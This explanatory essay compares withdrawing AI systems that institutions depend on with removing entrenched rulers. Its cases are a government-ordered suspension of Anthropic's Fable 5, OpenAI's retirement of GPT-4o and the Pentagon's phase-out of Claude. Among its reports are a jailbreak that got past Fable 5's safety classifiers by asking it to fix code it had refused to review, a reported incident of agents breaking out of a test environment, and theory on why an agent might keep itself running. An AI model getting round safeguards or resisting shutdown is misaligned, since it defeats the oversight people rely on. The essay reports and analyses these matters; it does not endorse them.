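# Withdrawing an AI system that institutions depend on, compared with removing an entrenched ruler

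## The claim that an AI system can simply be switched off

Hospitals, ministries, armies and companies now do part of their daily work through AI models and older kinds of automated software. They sometimes have to stop using a system because it turns out to be faulty, a government forbids it, or the company that owns it ends the service. Withdrawal means ending the use of such a system in an institution or a market. Its political counterpart, removal, means ending a ruler's hold on office before the term, or the ruler's own choice, would end it. Many people think withdrawal is the easy case, because a harmful AI system runs on machines that can be switched off, whereas an entrenched ruler may stay until a court, an electorate or an army removes him.

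Much of this claim is true. Whoever runs the servers can cut off access to an AI system in minutes, without a vote. The system has none of the protections of a president, who normally serves a fixed term, commands soldiers, and loses office early only through a procedure in which he may answer the charges against him.

Specialists largely agree that switching off an AI system is technically possible. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial". In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, an agency report from the same month, Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security specialist at the University of Toronto, says the organisation that deployed an AI agent (a program that can act with little supervision) stops it by denying it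 computing power. Even Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper about possible routes to human extinction, accept that switching off is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, provided that someone identifies the danger in time, the activity runs on machines that people can reach, and stopping it does not create a worse hazard than letting it run.

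A program that has spread to many machines is hard to switch off. Papernot imagines an AI system used to distribute a computer worm, which defenders would have to interrupt on every infected device at once. But an office that uses a commercial model usually reaches it through a paid account on somebody else's servers. The model is easy to switch off in that setting, and the main difficulty is the harm that stopping it would do.

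### The reply from dependence

In 2023 officials at the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked Oly Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, whether people could just unplug an AI that got too dangerous. His written answer, *Can't we just unplug it?* (2023), lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism. Dependence matters most for institutions, because they can come to depend on even a slow, fully visible program on a single server.

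Sourbut starts from the phrase "too big to fail", which he says usually means that nobody can let a thing fail without substantial damage to other things. A useful and widely used system gets into that position when other valuable things come to depend on it. Unplugging it then becomes less attractive, because whoever decides has to weigh the damage against the danger. People who would lose a livelihood, a comfort or a way of life also have a motive to fight the withdrawal. Sourbut suspects that this motive matters more than the damage itself, since it raises the question of who the "we" in "can we just unplug it" are. People struggle to agree on climate and energy, where the harm is fairly clear, and he expects them to struggle more where they dispute the risk.

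He also predicted that the first real obstacles to unplugging AI would come from this kind of collateral damage, with emotional attachment producing perhaps as much of the pressure as economic reliance. The essay relies on analogy and reports no attempt to withdraw an AI system, so only actual withdrawals can show how strong its proposed mechanism is.

Sienicki and Sienicki restated the point in October 2026, writing that the technical ability to stop a system can coexist with strong practical pressure to keep it running. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but still find it hard to act because it has no workable alternative. Its effective control has then weakened, even though it keeps its formal power. They do not think this is inevitable, since independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work and tested changeover procedures all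 make stopping easier.

The same paper treats the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors: whether people can locate the harmful process, observe what it does, and isolate it; whether somebody has effective authority to act; how far important functions depend on the system; and how much independent fallback exists. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify the form of the function, so it works as a checklist but yields no predictions. Having a plug to pull helps only with isolation and leaves the other five factors unchanged.

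Institutions may also depend on an AI system for reasons that have little to do with whether the work would get done without it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering, describes controllers who see that a system should go offline but are unwilling to act. Some earn revenue through the system, and others run a critical service that would break without it. Powerful investors may resist limits on their returns, and decision-makers who have staked money and reputation on a project may be slow to admit that it has problems. Such a decision-maker could defend a system even if his office had little need for it.

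Vermeer thinks the switch is trivial to build but doubts that anyone would use it. He told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned," because a shutdown would disrupt operations and hurt the operator's competitive position.

One can take this reply too far. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, a newspaper article of September 2026, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out that a user who loses the connection to OpenAI can switch to Anthropic, then to a model from Amazon, Google or xAI, and then to a Chinese one. He means this as a warning that cutting off one model would not stop a rogue agent, but it also helps an institution that wants to get rid of a particular model. If substitutes are that close, the institution depends on having some model for the task and can drop any given supplier with little disruption. How close they are depends on how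 much the institution has built around one product.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines how often people stop harmful AI in practice. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop was possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents.

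That counts against the idea that an owner can simply switch a system off. It is weaker evidence for Sourbut's view, because the incidents include deepfakes and frauds, where no institution relied on the system, and a database of reported harms probably misses systems that were turned off before they did much damage. Perez concludes instead that stopping a system is an institutional practice, and that a button is only one part of it. His simplest example is a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and became caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

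### The terms, and a tennis club

A small example fixes the vocabulary. Suppose a tennis club uses a program that allocates courts, collects fees and sends reminders.

If the committee drops the program and pins a sheet of paper to the clubhouse door instead, it has withdrawn the program. Buying a rival program is also a kind of withdrawal, called replacement, but it leaves the club as reliant on software as before.

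An institution depends on a system when it cannot do a task to its usual standard without that system. Members of a tennis club could still play without the program, but with more queuing and more quarrels. If the club had come to expect neither, it would count as dependent. Dependence therefore comes in degrees, and an institution can raise or lower it by changing what it expects.

Switching cost is the money, time, lost output, retraining and renewed approval involved in moving from one system to another. For the club, that means a new subscription, several evenings of copying member records, double-booked courts in the first fortnight, new screens for volunteers to learn, and a new decision by the treasurer about who may handle card payments. Lock-in occurs when these costs keep the club using a program it would not choose if it were starting afresh.

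A fallback is a person, an older process or a second system that can take over when the first one stops. The sheet of paper is a fallback only while someone still at the club remembers how members used to share out Saturday mornings.

Entrenchment is the hold a ruler gains on office by controlling the courts, party, electoral authority or armed forces that could remove him. A club chairman can have a similar hold on a smaller scale. The club's rules let members vote him out at the annual meeting, but over ten years he has chosen the people who count the votes and the people who decide who is a member. The rule is still in force, but everyone who would have to apply it owes their position to him.

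The chairman holds an office, and the program does some of the office's work. When the chairman leaves, his powers pass to a successor under the rules, and court bookings continue the next morning as usual. Withdrawing the program changes nobody's authority, but it stops the bookings. The two removals are therefore difficult for different reasons. A ruler can refuse, bargain, threaten and call in favours. The program can do none of these things, but the company that sells it and the people who would lose by its withdrawal can do several of them to keep it in use.

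The distinction between the holder of an office and the machinery of the office is less clear in practice. Entrenched rulers also have dependants, who lose their jobs and contracts when the ruler goes, and a ruler who has run everything through personal loyalties may leave an administration that barely functions without him. Even so, the distinction prevents the common mistake of concluding that software must be easy to withdraw because it has no power of its own.

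Some AI systems might one day resist withdrawal. Perez treats this as a separate problem, citing theoretical work on why a goal-directed agent would tend to keep itself running and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. In the cases compared here, any resistance came from people, not from the systems themselves. The cases therefore test the switch-off claim under conditions favorable to it. If withdrawing even an inert system is slow or disruptive, that counts against the claim without any assumption about what machines might do to protect themselves. However, a quick and easy withdrawal would not show how withdrawing a resisting system would go.

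### Five questions for every case

A software contract and a presidency have little in common on the surface, so the comparison needs the same questions on both sides.

1. Who can order it?
2. How long does it take?
3. What stops working?
4. Who or what takes over?
5. Does it last?

Several parties may hold part of the power to order a withdrawal. An owner can end a service for everyone, a customer can end only its own use, and a government can impose a ban only where the law allows it. In the United States, the government has little of this power. Perez finds no AI-specific American law that grants a power to halt a running system. Seven of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam contain binding requirements about stopping.

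The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). After a reported incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026. It would ensure that a switch exists and settle who may order its use, but a hospital that relied on the system would still have to find its own fallback.

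How long it takes to withdraw an AI system depends on when the count starts. Access may end minutes after the order, but the order may come years after the first complaint, so either figure alone can mislead. The same is true of removing a ruler, since a vote that takes an afternoon may follow a long struggle to hold it.

Asking what stops working when an AI system is withdrawn shows directly how much an institution depends on it. Work that becomes slower or worse counts too. The Pentagon faced this question on a large scale in 2026, when it set out to withdraw Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Asking who takes over distinguishes withdrawal from replacement. When a ruler is removed, it also distinguishes a successor who holds office under the old rules from one who seized it.

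Both the withdrawal of an AI system and the removal of a ruler can be reversed. An owner can restore a model about as fast as it cut the model off, and a ruler can return with the help of voters or soldiers. The ruler's removal may even be easier to make permanent, because his successor usually has strong reasons to keep him out, while the customers of a withdrawn system may badly want it back.

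## Two public models withdrawn: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer from Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, less than five hours after receiving a government order. The model was back after 19 days. OpenAI had removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days because users protested, and retired it again in February 2026. Fable 5's withdrawal and GPT-4o's first withdrawal were both reversed even though conditions for withdrawal were nearly ideal, since one company controlled access to each model and could end it without anyone else's consent.

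### The evening of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside a second model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it for defensive security work.

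Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The security specialist Katie Moussouris, cited in the research firm Forrester's analysis *Total Recall*, says the researchers asked the model to fix some code after it had refused to review the code for security flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the government's order to a call on Thursday 11 June between Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and White House officials. The call was about something else, but Jassy mentioned the jailbreak. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

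On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that people could get the same results from other models, but this did not persuade the officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter that reached the company at 5:21pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before it could let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model.

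The order did not restrict American users. But the United States treats giving a controlled product to a foreigner on American soil as an export, so the restriction also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Forrester's analysts point out that a company able to verify citizenship could have kept serving Americans, although it would also have had to ensure that its resellers and business customers verified citizenship too.

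The shutdown took most of the evening. Anthropic posted a notice at about 8:50pm, according to the copy in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) on IsDown, a website that tracks outages. By about 9:26pm, Amazon's cloud business had announced that it was revoking access in all regions at Anthropic's request (IsDown, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison reported in his blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he could still use the model at 9:01pm. He then ran a script that sent it "hi" about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58pm. At 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive had arrived, he got an error message advising him to use Opus 4.8, a less capable Claude model.

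### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic, so the government's reasons come mostly from officials who spoke to reporters. One official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) gave the jailbreak as the reason and said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a further reason from one unnamed source, who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already got into Mythos. Albergotti could not establish how they came to suspect it, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter in their talks.

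The administration and Anthropic disagree about the hours before the letter. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior White House official, quoted by Politico and then by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, spoke of "begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's side complains of a 90-minute deadline and no earlier warning. Both accounts could be accurate, because several hours of calls on a Friday is still very short notice. In both accounts, Anthropic could have withdrawn the model earlier but declined to do so until the law required it, though it also denied that there was a serious danger.

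Congress had not written that law with AI models in mind. The Commerce Department had no AI-specific statute to use, so it relied on its power over exports. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Quartz (2026) reported that Trump personally authorised the restriction.

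Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global (2026) reported. Four members of Congress, including Ted Lieu, who sponsors the kill-switch bill, asked in a letter dated 18 June whether Commerce had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the statute requires before controlling an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the department was "on very shaky legal ground".

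Anthropic complied anyway. It could answer the charges only in phone calls before a deadline, a shorter procedure than a president facing removal gets, and this explains much of the withdrawal's speed.

The company mainly objected that the finding did not justify a recall. In its statement that night, it said the technique had found a few minor flaws that people already knew about, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. When it later tested this, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws as Fable 5 had. Amazon's report also contained one piece of code demonstrating an attack, and every model that Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

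If those results are right, the withdrawal took very little away from an attacker, who could have used any of the other models. But the results come from the company that wanted its product back. Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When a congresswoman pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside Commerce. Anthropic says researchers from that body tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

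Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with fair and clear rules. But it doubts that any company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it argued that a rule allowing a recall for every narrow jailbreak would halt all new releases.

### The return on 1 July

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by the Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, allowing Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably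 because the government could approve its users by name. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

Anthropic had to change the model's safeguards and make promises about its own conduct. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests, which then go to Opus 4.8. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the company's commitments in Lutnick's letter of release: to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet them or circumstances changed.

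Customers therefore got back a slightly different product. Some complained that it now refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article. The order had worked as a means of bargaining, since the administration had wanted changes from Anthropic and gave the model back once it had them.

Reports of the suspension's length vary because they count to different days. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) counts the 19 days until the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Some accounts wrongly say the model returned on 18 June. Anthropic's post gives 1 July, Herrera and Nolan found the models still offline on the evening of 18 June, and the four members of Congress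 complained that day of the model's "continued unavailability". At least one website, Tech Jacks Solutions, announced the return too soon and retracted the story on 22 June in *Earlier Report That the Fable 5 API Had Been Restored* (2026).

### What customers lost

Anthropic could withdraw the model within an evening because no customer had a copy of it. People used it through Anthropic's own services or through cloud companies that cut access when Anthropic asked them to.

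Fable 5 was also only three days old when it was withdrawn, so few users can have built much on it, though Anthropic protested that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Forrester's analysts judged that most large companies had not yet connected the model to their products in any meaningful way and were unlikely to suffer substantial harm. They warned that the next suspension might come later in a model's life.

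Customers who had started using Fable 5 could replace it with Anthropic's other models, which kept running. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in Copilot, its programming assistant, the same day but kept the other Claude models available, including Opus 4.8. Notion, which makes software for notes and office work, switched its customers' automated agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) lists the matter as a minor incident lasting 18 days and 19 hours.

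There is little evidence of real loss. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, claimed hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, but names no hospital and no task that stopped. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies which had already integrated the model might see their service interrupted, but this was a forecast. Security teams that relied on Mythos 5 are more likely to have suffered. Axios reported that its removal had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, and IAPP reported that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the White House to lift the restrictions, though neither report put a figure on the damage.

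Politicians abroad worried more about who had given the order. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that those who control another country's infrastructure can unplug it. The order targeted foreign users, who had no say in it. For them, the problem was that an AI system could be switched off so easily.

A model that customers had built on for a year would have made a harder test, and GPT-4o comes closer to one.

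### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Some users had grown attached to the older model, which had a reputation for flattering people, and they objected strongly. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts.

OpenAI (2026) gave its own account in a 29 January post announcing the second withdrawal. According to the post, a group of subscribers had said that they needed more time to move some kinds of work, such as coming up with creative ideas, to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and way of talking. The need for time comes from the effort of switching and shrinks as people adapt, but a preference for one model's manner might last much longer.

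OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said it had used the complaints to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality and let users adjust how warm or enthusiastic the replies are. It wanted to concentrate on the models most people use, and it said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That figure probably understates the remaining demand. Only paying subscribers could pick a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), and OpenAI did not say whether its percentage counted all users or only subscribers. If it counted all users and one in twenty paid, the same people would make up 2 per cent of those who had the choice. That is still a small minority, but a daily share cannot measure how much those users cared.

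The retirement was also only partial. Developers could still call GPT-4o from their own programs through OpenAI's programming interface (API), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April in the customised versions of ChatGPT they had built. Old conversations continued with newer models. OpenAI thus cut off individual subscribers first and gave organisations that had built something on GPT-4o more time to move.

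The second withdrawal remained in effect within ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, a help page dating from after GPT-5.5's release, describes temporary access to some older models for large customers but still lists GPT-4o as retired.

### Users compared with a ruler's supporters

In these cases, GPT-4o's admirers came closest to resembling the followers of a threatened ruler. They wanted that particular model, regardless of what newer ones could do. Sourbut had predicted that such attachment would be a source of resistance, and in August 2025 it helped lead one of the world's largest AI companies to reverse the model's withdrawal.

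GPT-4o's users, though, could only complain and cancel their subscriptions. A ruler's supporters can vote for him or his party, and some of them may be judges or carry weapons. If he is removed, they can try to return him to office at the next election. Complaints were enough in August, when OpenAI had given users no time to adjust. By February the company had spent six months making its newer models more like GPT-4o, and most users had switched. The rest had no vote in the decision and no way to force OpenAI to change it.

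Anthropic was the most effective opponent of the Fable 5 order. It could send engineers to Washington, its chief executive could call cabinet members, and it had a far greater interest in the model's return than any customer did. Although it was already fighting a separate dispute with the Pentagon, it got the model back in under three weeks. The company was the closest thing Fable 5 had to a ruler's party. GPT-4o had no such defender because its own owner withdrew it.

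Customers did win a concession from Anthropic after Fable 5 returned. The company had planned to drop the model from ordinary subscriptions after 7 July and charge for it by use. It extended the deadline to 12 July after an online backlash, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). It later decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans from 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed this mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model.

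Customers' threat to leave had force in that case because a rival sold something close to what they stood to lose. The people who loved GPT-4o had a weaker threat because they were attached to that particular model, which no competitor sold. Cancelling would have cost OpenAI some money without getting them the model back. Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them were building their own versions.

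## The Pentagon's withdrawal of Claude, February to October 2026

The US Department of Defense had used Claude since 2024 and had arranged part of its intelligence work around it, whereas hardly anyone had come to depend on Fable 5 before Anthropic withdrew it. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using them, 220 days after the order and about a month after its own deadline. Its withdrawal of Claude has the fullest public record so far of any case in which an institution withdrew an AI system it relied on.

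The dispute was over contract terms. In autumn 2025 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the company thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing and that Congress had written surveillance law without AI in mind. The department replied that it wanted to conduct neither mass surveillance of Americans nor lethal autonomous warfare. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said such surveillance was already illegal. But the department would not let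 a supplier veto lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends that position on practical grounds, arguing that a vendor who reserves control over lawful uses of a critical tool creates uncertainty for the people who have to fight with it.

### What the department used Claude for

The Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, from March 2025, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The department therefore had no second model ready to replace it there.

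Claude's main task was to go through large volumes of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise the material faster than an analyst could, a source told CBS News (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Claude did much of this work inside the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir, which the Pentagon uses to organise its intelligence. In an October report republished by MyJoyOnline, the BBC said that analysts used Maven to call up satellite imagery and drone footage, and that the data then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology when compiling one-page briefs for their superiors.

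Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies military AI at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software. It had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

Reuters reported in March, in an article republished by Military Times, that Pentagon staff also widely used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that developers had built agents to sift through large amounts of data. These developers stood to lose the agents they had built, while an analyst who only asked Claude questions could ask another model instead.

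Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 itself, but only the department and its contractors could switch off Claude Gov. Once they had installed a model, Anthropic could not access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users typed, according to evidence that the government did not rebut in court. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

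### The order of 27 February

At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm that Friday to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep and the second that it was too important to lose. Hegseth also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting.

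Anthropic refused. At 3:47pm on Friday 27 February, Trump posted an order on social media for every agency to stop using Anthropic's products at once, but allowed six months for those, like the Department of War, that used them "at various levels". About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and in the same post required the company to keep serving the department for up to six months.

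Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it failed to help during the phase-out. Amodei had already offered more than once to help the department switch suppliers. The threat suggests the government's immediate worry was losing Claude too soon.

Civilian agencies received the same order and carried it out much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the General Services Administration removed Anthropic's models from a shared government AI service. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. The Treasury had removed all Anthropic models from its systems by the end of that week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told its staff to identify what depended on the model.

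These agencies had used Claude under a government-wide agreement only since August 2025, though some had bought it earlier by other routes, and none was about to use it in a war. The contrast is rough because the court record shows when they cut off access but shows little about what their staff lost. Still, every institution received the President's order on the same afternoon, and how long each took to obey seems to have depended mostly on how much it had built on the model.

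To implement the order, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued a memo giving commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, including those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same period to stop using the products on defence work. CBS News dates the memo to 6 March, while Judge Lin dates it to 5 March.

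Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for "mission-critical activities" in direct support of national security operations "where no viable alternative exists", and the applicant had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. In effect, a unit could keep Claude only by proving that it depended on it completely, and a unit with a slower or clumsier alternative would not qualify.

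The six months from the President's order ended on 27 August, and Davies's 180 days from 6 March ended on 2 September.

### Where seven months went

Changing the model itself was a matter of minutes, according to Scientific American. A source close to Palantir told the magazine that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". The delay came from what people had attached to Claude and from the approvals that any replacement needed.

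Removing Claude from Maven was the largest single job. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code. One of them said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Elsewhere, too, technicians had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software separately.

Every replacement also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security and had helped the military adopt chatbots, said certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that it would take months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months".

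Saunders's estimate was too high for this case if the department did finish by October. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the move as fast-tracked, so officials probably hurried the reviews. An institution without the Pentagon's authority over its own security rules might have had to wait as long as Saunders estimated.

Finding another supplier took the Pentagon less time than replacing Claude. OpenAI announced a contract with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post, Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*. But on 8 June, more than halfway through the six months, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for Claude's classified work, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

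Staff then had to learn the new models' faults. People who have used one model for months know which requests it handles badly and which answers need a second look. Lauren Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, feared that the risk of it would be somewhat higher early in the transition, because people would look for Claude's familiar mistakes while its successor made different ones. She expected the heaviest users to be the most exposed, since they had built the most around Claude and knew its weaknesses best. This was a forecast made in the first days of the phase-out, but it identifies a difficulty in switching models that a completion date would not show.

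Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters in March that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to prolong the phase-out, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors were debating whether to move quickly to a rival or to remove Claude in a way they could reverse.

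This was a sensible bet in March. On the 4th, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Officials act much the same way when they cannot tell whether a threatened ruler is finished, because they would look foolish if they rushed to serve the successor and the old ruler stayed, and they lose little by waiting until somebody checks on them.

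The war with Iran gave commanders a better reason to wait. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, the day after the order. Fortune (2026) reported a week later that the military was still using Anthropic's technology in the war, where AI was helping to identify targets quickly. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that had once taken days of analysis. He was describing AI in general, so his figures do not measure Claude's share, but they show why a commander might have preferred not to change tools that month.

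One official told Reuters that staff had gone back to doing some of Claude's jobs by hand, including searches of large datasets, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. They obeyed because "no one wants to end their career over this", but the official thought the change wasteful. Developers missed Claude Code. A senior official acknowledged their frustration but said they should not rely on a single tool.

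So the department had a slower fallback for some tasks. It is unclear how much slower it was, or in how many offices, because the account comes from one anonymous official in the third week of the phase-out. The department avoided a larger test of its older methods by keeping Claude running elsewhere until it had a replacement.

### Two accounts of September

On 10 September, after both deadlines had passed, Michael told reporters at a defence industry conference that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

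Several people familiar with the matter gave the BBC a different account. They said that in the last days of September the department was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in operations against Iran. They regarded it as a critical tool for sorting through large amounts of information. Multiple sources said it was embedded in Maven.

Some of this is consistent. If a tenth of the work remained on 10 September, some people would still have been using Claude two weeks later, and they might well have been the ones who found it hardest to give up. Michael also did not explain what he was counting. If he meant systems, removing Claude from ninety per cent of them could still leave far more than ten per cent of the use, if the busiest systems were left until last.

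The accounts of Maven are harder to reconcile. If it still used Claude in late September, Michael was wrong about the most important system. His "months ago" also does not quite fit with the testing reported in June, though Maven could have switched early in the summer while testing continued for other systems. Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic and had reason to report success. The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials, most of whom valued Claude, and some of them may have been describing an arrangement that had recently ended. Neither side produced records, so it is uncertain when Maven stopped using Claude.

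This disagreement led to the department's announcement. The BBC heard that Claude was still widely used and asked the Pentagon about it. On Monday 5 October, an official replied that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". A spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same sentence. Neither outlet reported when the department had stopped using the products or why it had missed its deadline. Lauren Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed "these things are not just plug and play".

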